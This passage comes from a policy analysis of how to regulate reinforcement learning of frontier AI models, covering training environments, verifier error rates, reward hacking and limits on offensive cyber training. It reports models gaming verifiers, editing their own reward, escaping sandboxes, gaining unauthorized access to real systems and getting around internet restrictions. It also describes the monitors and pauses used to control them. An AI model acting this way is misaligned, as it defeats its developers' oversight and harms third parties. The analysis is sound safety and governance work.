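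*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes an RL stage for a commercial model in the Chinese Qwen family that used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. Each pair had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while staying within its reach, and finding such pairs took extensive filtering and repeated runs of the model. Patel and AJ conclude that RL can be efficient in data but is certainly inefficient in compute. Qwen's next stage covered more than 20 subjects, and its developer did not publish the number of samples, which Patel and AJ believe was much larger.

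None of these experiments involved a task like a 249-turn software repair, and the gains from thousands of repositories suggest that models need varied practice to learn long tasks. Even so, a limit on the number of tasks constrains a developer least where the base model already has most of the skill. If that skill is dangerous, a handful of tasks might be enough to bring it out.

### A count, a register or a review

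A cap on the number of environments or tasks could still slow training on long tasks in many different environments, but it would lead to repeated disputes over how to count them. Using the numbers as a trigger for other requirements would do less harm. For example, a developer might have to run new tests whenever it adds a new kind of environment to its training mix, however many tasks that environment contains. The tests would then at least happen when training turns to something new.

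A register would list every environment in a run with its source, subject, number of tasks, type of verifier and the runs that used it. It could include a hash of each environment's files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them, so that an inspector could check whether the environment in use is the one on the list. A register limits nothing by itself, but reviewers can use it to see which environments exist and to draw samples.

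Under a review requirement, a developer could not train on an environment until somebody had approved it. The two best-known AI developers now do versions of this themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, confirms others' reports that the company flagged over 10% of the environments it was training on. Some could be gamed, and others were misconfigured or contained broken tasks. Anthropic resumed training on them only after they were repaired. The review took place in April, when the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month.

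Anthropic had automated monitors before then, but a person had to rule on each flag, and by the spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. During the freeze it wrote a specification that every environment must now meet, rebuilt the review process, and required repaired environments to pass certification again before use in another run. This supports the interviewees' view that the bottleneck is checking environments rather than producing them.

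The 10% is a share of environments, not of tasks or compute, so the affected share of training could have been much larger or smaller. The figure also comes from one company applying its own standards. Anthropic acknowledges that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long, and that its monitors miss other flaws. In a September follow-up, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. It had separately paused some environments because they were dangerous rather than faulty.

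OpenAI's approach applies the review to the whole run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It models this documentation on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear operators use to show that a system is safe enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only the RL stage and call for AI agents to clean up training datasets, alongside manual review and quality checks.

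A Chinese account, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in more detail. Agents look for faulty environments and repair them. A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report on the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice at the time, and they set no pass mark for an environment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before each move from research to internal use to release.

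A regulator would have to set the pass mark. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, who worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, gives one practical rule. If the environment's own software fails more than 5% of the time, the developer should repair it before blaming the model. In one example, a simulated sales database returns old records when it is busy. The model acts sensibly on what it sees, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. A second reviewer could measure a failure rate again, which isn't possible with a judgment that an environment is realistic.

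Outsiders have also begun to get access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four independent assessors, who can see training data and source code when their work requires it. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans to publish a report on whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

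CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that such checks hardly exist in China. They estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction, and they plan to place their own staff inside companies to find and fix broken environments. They also say two-thirds of the environments released by the Chinese company Xiaomi leaked information through their records of past code changes. They don't explain how they arrived at that share, so it justifies looking into the problem but can't be treated as a measurement.

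The labor for a review looks affordable. If monitors flagged a tenth of 100,000 environments and a person spent a full day on each, the review would take about 40 people working for a year, a small expense beside $240 million of compute. Finding 40 people who can judge the tasks would be harder. Developers also benefit, because repaired tasks stop wasting compute, which helps explain why they review voluntarily. But this means a review for quality can make an RL run more effective. If the purpose is to slow dangerous training, reviewers also have to ask what a working environment teaches.

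### Copies, generated tasks and other uses

Environments are software, so they lack the physical signs that make chips a convenient target. A developer can copy one in moments, and it draws no noticeable electricity. Purchases from outside companies do leave contracts and invoices, but one founder told Barber and Denain that developers were making substantially more of their environments in-house. One reason is to keep their training priorities confidential. Companies with popular products, such as Cursor, can also build tasks from their users' data. A limit that relied on sales records would lead developers to build more environments in-house.

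Models can now write environments, which weakens the argument from scarcity more than anything else. *Agent-World*, *EnvScaler* and *EnvFactory* all generate environments automatically and report gains from them. People who buy environments are less impressed. One researcher complained that most copies of websites are buggy products of careless AI coding, and that many are useless. Both can be true, since a developer can generate many environments and keep the few that work. But the developer is then using compute to get tasks, as Qwen's developer did when it filtered its 4,000 pairs. A cap on purchased tasks would in effect become a limit on generation, which a FLOP limit could cover directly.

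The last difficulty is that environments have several legitimate uses. Developers can use the same simulated network or repository to train a model by RL, test it, or produce worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning. One startup employee estimated that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A ban on possessing certain environments would therefore mostly affect training, but it would also take tools away from people who test models for dangerous abilities.

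A limit that applied only to RL would still let developers use environments for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs one good solution per task, while RL needs many varied attempts, and a founder said that developers behind the leaders often prefer fine-tuning. The gains in *EnvScaler* and in *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* came from fine-tuning. To cover it, a rule on environments would have to apply to every use that changes a model's weights, and developers would have to avoid training on the environments they reserve for testing.

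## Verifiers: the quality of the reward signal

Some of the environments that Anthropic flagged in 2026 let a model earn a high score without doing the work, which is a fault in the verifier. A regulator could target verifiers directly, either by capping their accuracy or by setting a minimum for it.

### Five kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key. For software, developers mostly use unit tests, which check the program's results on chosen inputs against the expected ones. A formal proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, checks that every step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. When no single answer is right, a developer can write a list of criteria (a rubric) and have a language model (a judge) score each answer against it. Developers used learned preference models to train chatbots before they used any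 of these verifiers. To build a preference model, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a model to predict which answer people would prefer.

| Verifier | Cost per rollout | Typical error | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Almost nothing | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Mathematics, multiple choice, short factual answers |
| Unit tests | Processor time | Accept wrong programs that no test catches | Software |
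| Formal proof checker | Processor time, plus the work of stating the problem formally | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement | Mathematics and some software |
| Rubric and judge | One or more calls to a language model | Accepts poor answers that look good | Reports, medicine, law, writing |
| Learned preference model | One pass through a model | Score keeps rising after quality stops | Almost any answer |

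A false positive is a wrong rollout that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from a survey of 58 studies. On the MATH500 test, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Small details of the software matter a lot. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that differed from the key only in how they were written.

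Unit tests usually err by accepting wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Proof checkers verify proofs very reliably but can't check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. An audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs reported 4,833 problems, including trivially true statements and unprovable ones.

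Among verifiers, language-model judges vary most in reliability. When the "answer" was only a symbol such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase, a judge based on Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for one based on OpenAI's o1. But the type of verifier doesn't determine whether it errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. When language models wrote extra tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

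### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. In his account, a task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows quality, and the score can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. A model trained on such a task gets many updates, each carrying a lot of information.

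Wei supports the law by observing that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks tend not to become popular, so few benchmarks could provide evidence against the law. The behavior of developers is better evidence. Developers began with mathematics and code, and a founder told Barber and Denain that office workflows would "explode" next because AI companies look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable.

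Experiments in fields without clean answers partly support the law. In medicine, developers can train on rubrics, but the results depend heavily on who wrote them. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained on rubrics written with the help of reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, against 32.0 for rubrics written without them. In another, a weak judge made modest errors on medical rubrics at first, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so training had raised the model's rubric scores, apparently without improving its medical ability.

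The law seems right that it is harder to train models on work that is hard to check, but none of this shows that the relationship is proportional. How checkable a task is can also change. Wei points out that people can make a task more checkable by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. A regulator who listed uncheckable skills would therefore have to keep revising the list. Within a single task, RL mostly improves the part that the verifier checks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees observed that many programs pass the unit tests but only some reflect good engineering decisions.

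### Scores that rose on coin flips

If learning depended strictly on reward quality, a reward with no information would teach nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the usual check with a series of worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model already specialized in mathematics, and measured its accuracy on MATH500, which started at 49.4%.

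| Reward | Gain on MATH500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer, from 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The effect didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse when trained on wrong or random rewards. It was also much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. There, rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

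In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability should cancel out, but clipping can prevent this. Under a common setting, training stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so clipping can stop its decreases but not its increases. The model therefore becomes more likely to do what it already did most often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code that it can't run, and the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added only about 11.5 points, so the shift to code explains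 at most about half of the gain.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The study also found that the starting score was probably too low, because the prompt format did not suit the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that its training data overlapped with Qwen's, and attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can help only if the starting model can already produce the useful behavior.

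These accounts give different mechanisms, but in each of them much of the ability came from the starting model. This fits the experiment by Wang and colleagues in which training for varied output, with no reward for answers, recovered most of the gain from training on one problem. So a regulator can't judge a verifier by how much scores rise during training, because a verifier that gave rewards at random would rate fairly well by that measure.

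The result for wrong answer keys has held up less well. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-checked the "wrong" keys with a language model and by hand, and removed the 16.4% that were correct or couldn't be shown to be wrong. A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored about 9 points lower on MATH500 than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded for the box alone. Training with random numbers as keys left the model worse than before training. This doesn't refute the coin-flip result, because a random key consistently rewards a particular wrong answer and a coin flip doesn't.

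### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A verifier that accepts wrong rollouts at rate ρ₊ and rejects right ones at rate ρ₋ gives a right rollout an average score of 1 − ρ₋ and a wrong one ρ₊. The difference between them is the signal that the model learns from:

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

On the MATH500 figures above, the rule-based checker has a J of about 0.90 and the language model about 0.50. For random errors, the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning speed is proportional to J, with no learning when J is zero and collapse when it is negative. In the paper's code experiments, false positives harmed learning somewhat more than false negatives at equal J.

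Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random verifier error training can tolerate. All three list an affiliation with Handshake AI, a company that sells training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems and, with a set probability, reversed every test result in a group of rollouts. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890, though the margin of error allows a loss of nearly 3. The loss was about 2 points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at 40%. In theory, training tolerates these errors because reversing a group turns its advantages A into −A, so the average update becomes (1 − 2p)A, where p is the share of groups reversed, and keeps the right direction until p reaches one half. Reversing individual rollouts did more harm, lowering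 the score by nearly 4 points at only 10%.

Real verifiers don't make mistakes at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can learn to trigger those mistakes in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, on long sums of decimals, where a perfect verifier is easy to build, and added specific faults to the verifier. When it rejected right answers in one format, the models learned another format and nearly caught up. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed them, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector.

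False positives were far worse. One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report pass rates of 85.6% for the clean run, 64.3% for the "Certainly" run and 0.6% for the "python" run. In the "Certainly" run, the model added the word and otherwise reasoned normally, while in the "python" run it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output.

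Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is the average advantage, as a perfect verifier would assign it, over the set S of rollouts that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1 / |S|) × Σ A*(y), for every rollout y in S

Frequent triggers led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. The error rate alone didn't predict the result. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models.

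These findings come from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and none trained on long agentic tasks.

### A rising score without the skill

Reward hacking makes the training score useless as a measure of progress. Suppose a model solves 20% of its tasks and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong rollouts, which gives a score of 28%. If the model learns which wrong rollouts pass, the score can rise to 100% while the model still solves 20% or fewer. In Egashira and colleagues' runs with near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. Nearly every rollout then got the same score, so the models learned little in the remaining nine-tenths of the run.

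This problem occurs in ordinary products. Auriel W describes a customer-support environment that rewards the model for changing a ticket's status to "resolved", so the model learns to click the button without solving the customer's problem. Cheating can be extreme when the model can edit the verifier itself. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and could honestly solve 1.2% of the problems.

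Reward hacking breaks the link between the resources a developer uses for RL and what the model can do. A hacked run may use many FLOPs and tasks but leave the model no more dangerous than before. A limit based on the training score would still flag that run, even though the model had learned to cheat. A verifier that rejects right answers causes the opposite error, making a model look weaker than it is.

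### Why a cap on quality fails

Better verifiers make RL more effective, so a regulator who wanted to slow RL might cap their quality. But developers could easily meet such a cap without slowing much. A developer with a perfect verifier could reverse the scores of a randomly chosen fifth of its groups, lowering J from 1 to 0.6. Based on Plesner and colleagues' figures, it would lose about a point. If learning speed is proportional to J, the developer could make up the difference with about 1.7 times the training.

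The regulator could instead restrict the type of verifier, for example by allowing only small judges. This would slow training more. In a single comparison by Plesner and colleagues, a model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 0.871 at its best, and one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 0.704. But weak judges are also easy to fool. In one run described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it.

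In a sense the cap would then have worked, because a collapsed model gains no dangerous skill. But the developer wouldn't release that model. The developer would keep training with different settings until a run didn't collapse, and the resulting model could be one that cheats more subtly. Cheating can also spread through training data. In another experiment, six models were trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of RL. A model that has learned to satisfy a checker without doing the work is also harder to test for danger, which makes every other safety rule less reliable.

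### A minimum standard instead

A minimum standard would instead bar developers from using a verifier in an RL run until it met certain requirements, such as a limit on how many accepted rollouts are wrong, a barrier that stops the model from editing the verifier or finding the answer, and resistance to a set of known tricks. This would make mandatory what Barber and Denain's interviewees describe as normal good practice.

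The obvious objection is that the standard would speed up the training it is meant to control. Results from Gupta and Joshi's survey, from Zhu and Kang and from Plesner and colleagues show how much better checking can add:

| Improvement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Small model re-checks mathematics answers that the rules rejected | Accuracy up 2.6 points |
| Much more accurate mathematics checker | Accuracy up 0.8 points |
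| People correct the answer keys for database queries | Original keys had cost 5–12% of accuracy |
| Larger judge for code | Best score up from 0.704 to 0.871 |
| Stronger defenses around the graders of agent tasks | Cheating down from 6.5% to 0.8%, task success unchanged |

Stopping a verifier from rejecting right answers seems to raise capability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes wrongful rejections as particularly common in mathematics, where a developer can use a fast rule-based checker and have a small model recheck the answers it rejects. Stopping a verifier from accepting wrong answers may add much less. The last row comes from tests of finished models, not training, but an RL experiment also suggests this. Incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2.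 A standard that covered false positives and left false negatives to the developer would therefore give away less capability.

It would still speed up developers somewhat, because a verifier that resists cheating saves them from collapsed runs. I think the speedup would be modest at the leading companies, which already have strong commercial reasons to fix their verifiers, and larger at companies with poor verifiers.

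A more serious weakness is that a verifier standard does not limit dangerous capabilities. A developer could easily pass it with an excellent verifier for a dangerous skill. The standard would also favor subjects that are easy to check, such as software, over medicine or law, where a strict limit on errors might rule out most rubrics. It therefore makes sense only alongside a limit on something else, where it would make a run's FLOPs, tasks and scores better evidence of what the model has learned.

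### Measuring a verifier

A blind solve tests a task and its answer key by having a second expert attempt the task without seeing the answer. If the verifier rejects a sound solution, the key, the instructions or the verifier is at fault. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 database questions, with one person proposing each correction and a second checking it, and found errors in 372. Blind solves find false negatives and impossible tasks, but they are expensive for long tasks and show little about cheating, because an honest expert doesn't look for loopholes.

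A reviewer can audit a verifier for false positives by drawing a random sample of the rollouts it accepted and checking whether each one completed the task. The sample can be small. If the reviewer finds no errors in 100 rollouts, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, and 300 rollouts without errors lower that bound to about 1%.

The standard should limit the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong, rather than the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong ones. These can differ greatly on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves 2% of its attempts, near the minimum that environment developers want, and the verifier accepts every correct rollout and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 rollouts, the verifier accepts 200 correct ones and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the reinforced rollouts are wrong. If the model solved half its attempts, only about 1% of the rollouts the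 same verifier accepts would be wrong.

Reviewers also have to repeat the audit during the run. In a study outside RL that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. They recommend reporting both error rates, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with attempts to trick any judge.

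Held-out checks compare the training score with a score from a verifier not used in training, such as a hidden set of tests or a more careful grader. A widening gap suggests cheating. In a run on logic puzzles, the two scores began to separate at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 on a scale of 10. The problems should be newer than the model, or memorized answers will hide the gap, as probably happened with Qwen on MATH500.

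Occasional use of a trusted verifier can protect a run as well as measure it. When Egashira and colleagues used their perfect verifier at one step in ten, training was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing collapse took one step in two. Nobody has a perfect verifier for tasks without clear right answers, and a panel of judges is a weaker substitute than it looks. Nine leading models made such similar mistakes that, by one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's survey, their votes were worth about two independent ones.

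## Limits by training domain: offensive cyber tasks

A developer could use a verifier that meets every standard to teach a model to break into computer networks. A domain limit addresses this directly by restricting the kinds of task a developer may train on, whatever the number of FLOPs, tasks or environments. A domain is a set of tasks that exercise the same skill, such as exploiting software flaws. A complete rule would also have to name the models it covers and say whether it applies to supervised fine-tuning as well as RL.

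Such a limit can have one of three strengths. Under a ban, no attempt at a task in the domain may change the model's weights. Under a containment rule, the developer may train on the domain if it isolates the environments from other systems and monitors what the model does in them. Under a review rule, the developer may train after somebody has examined and approved the tasks or the run.

Only a ban necessarily changes what the model learns. Containment protects the outside world during training, but the finished model can be just as skilled as one trained without containment. The effect of a review depends on whether reviewers consider only the risks of running the training or also the risks of the resulting skill.

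### What OpenAI and Anthropic restricted in 2026

The restrictions of summer 2026 followed incidents in which models from both companies, during security tests, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, including those of the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had first stopped all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. Its two-week RL pause applied to its latest models intended for deployment, whatever the subject of their tasks. It also held back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to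 its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Only one of these measures restricted work based on its subject. Early in August, OpenAI found it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the most dangerous level of cyber skill in its safety policy. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The strictest requirements covered Astra, models specialized in cyber work, and all other cyber-related workloads. Many of these were still paused on 18 August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

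OpenAI also required monitoring for RL with tools on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

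Anthropic paused "higher-risk" RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment. In its tests of finished models, a similar classifier blocks the action and ends the task. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. Otherwise, RL could favor escape attempts that the classifier missed, and the model could learn to hide them. By 31 August, most RL had resumed, but some environments were waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier. Anthropic chose which environments to pause by risk, so the pause probably covered much of its offensive cyber training, along with other training.

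OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped a training run after the model got around the company's internet restrictions. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). OpenAI resumed RL and internal use on 1 October, which it described as "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, so the wider pause may have been shorter, since OpenAI decided on it later.

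The condition for resuming was that frontier models train offline. Agents search a stored copy of web pages instead of live sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI intends to keep this arrangement until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said what those safeguards would be. The arrangement was still in place in November, when IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI could also stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order.

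InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to security incidents.

| Restriction in 2026 | What determined its reach | Domain limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to RL environments, April | Any change, in any subject | No |
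| OpenAI stops runs that can execute code or reach the internet, July | Access to tools | No |
| OpenAI pauses RL for two weeks | Stage of training and intended use of the model | No |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned RL run until 28 August | Size of the run | No |
| OpenAI applies its strictest security to Astra and cyber work | Subject and model | Yes, containment |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments | Risk of the environment | Partly: containment, with review for some |
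| OpenAI halts its most capable models, September | Capability and access to tools | No |
| OpenAI trains frontier models offline, from October | Capability | No, containment in every subject |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Stage of training | No |

Neither company announced a ban on cyber training, and on 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it had trained to find, exploit and help repair software flaws. The domain limits of 2026 therefore set conditions on cyber training but let developers decide how much of it to do.

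### How much cyber skill comes from cyber training

A ban assumes that a model becomes dangerous at hacking mainly by practicing hacking. GPT-6 Cyber allows a rough test, because OpenAI ran it and two other models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to exploit a given flaw in a remote target. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives all three scores:

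| Model | Type | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Previous cyber model | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose flagship | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Astra with further cyber training | 48.5% |

The new cyber model scored 16.4 points above the previous generation's. Astra, the general-purpose model, accounts for 10.3 of those points, or 63%, and further cyber training added the other 6.1. A ban on specialized cyber versions would therefore have reduced OpenAI's gain by about six points.

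The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI ran the tests itself. Astra may have had cyber tasks in its own RL, in which case its score is not a baseline without cyber training. Astra also sometimes refuses cyber requests, and if OpenAI counted refusals as failures, the 6.1 points overstate the skill added by the further training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber won on most cyber tasks even when Astra did not refuse, but gives no separate score for those tasks.

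Astra's other results also suggest that considerable skill was present before the special training. In expert-led tests, it turned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to get from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level of cyber risk two months before it introduced GPT-6 Cyber.

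The effect of a ban depends on two quantities: the share of practice that cyber tasks took up, s, and the transfer rate t, meaning the gain in cyber skill from an hour of other practice divided by the gain from an hour of cyber practice. Suppose that the gains simply add up and that a developer under a ban gives the freed compute to other tasks. The model then keeps this fraction of its gain in cyber skill:

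fraction kept = t / (s + (1 − s) × t)

| Transfer rate t | Cyber tasks were 5% of practice | Cyber tasks were 50% of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 67% |

With a transfer rate of 0.5, banning offensive cyber tasks hardly affects a broad run, because the other 95% of the practice already produced most of the gain. With a rate of 0.01, the same ban removes most of the gain. A ban always removes more of the gain from a specialized run than from a broad one.

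Published experiments on transfer mostly concern mathematics, and their results are mixed. Tan and colleagues found that mathematics training barely improved their models at code and science, and Barber and Denain heard in interviews that mathematics tasks transfer poorly. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, a model trained on a mixture of environments did slightly worse than separate models each trained on one environment. But in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, training on a single mathematics problem also improved answers in other sciences. That training may have brought out ability the model already had.

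Transfer from ordinary software work to hacking is probably much higher than transfer from mathematics to code, but none of these experiments measured it. Exploiting a flaw and repairing a bug both require reading unfamiliar code, working out how an input reaches a faulty function, running the program and revising the attempt. Training two copies of one base model with the same FLOPs, one with cyber tasks and the other with extra software tasks in their place, could settle the question. Until a developer publishes such a comparison, ExploitGym gives the most direct evidence, and it suggests that a ban at a leading company would delay cyber skill but not prevent it.

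### Dangerous conduct that starts in other domains

Cyber skill is dangerous partly because a model may use it without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies said flaws in their RL environments were one source of their models' behavior. Those flaws can occur in any subject. A limit on cyber tasks would not have covered the training task behind OpenAI's September pause, which was a web search for a person who had written a blog post.

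Anthropic tested the link by training a model of the same class as its Opus models on 80 real RL environments that either had been reward-hacked in an earlier run or had turned out to be hackable. It then put the model in simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents, in which another language model imitated the results of every action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of third parties. It also tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the cyber simulations.

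Anthropic selected environments for a faulty verifier or a faulty task, not for hacking as a subject. The experiment therefore supports reviewing environments in general more than limiting cyber tasks. It doesn't show how much the subject matters, which would take a second model trained on sound cyber environments. Anthropic also does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause of the incidents. Still, a developer that banned every cyber task but kept its hackable spreadsheet and coding tasks could end up with a model that is willing to attack other systems and has learned much of the necessary skill from ordinary programming.

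A milder case occurred in February, during RL on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The prompts in some environments mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in other tasks too, where the prompts didn't mention one. Anthropic restored the weights from three days earlier and changed the environments before continuing. A limit on training in particular subjects can't easily prevent a habit from spreading between tasks within a single run.

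A ban could remove training that makes a model safer. OpenAI's training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). When tested without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left alone a tempting target outside its assignment in 99.93% of attempts. The earlier cyber model's violation rate was about 5%, according to The Insider. The improvement may be smaller in real use, since the test resembled the training, and OpenAI worries that models recognize tests and behave differently in them. But a model can hardly learn to respect the boundaries of a security assignment without practicing on such assignments, which a ban on the subject would prevent.

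### Debugging, defense and attack

Knowing about a flaw in a program helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to break in. OpenAI makes this point about its own models in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and has said elsewhere that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely harming defensive uses. The company sells cyber tools, so it has a commercial interest in that view, but the reports on GPT-6 Cyber support it, since the same work can evidently be described as attack or defense. Help Net Security writes that OpenAI used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. TechCrunch's account, which The Vanguard USA cites, describes scanning for 948 potential issues and preparing patches for them. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

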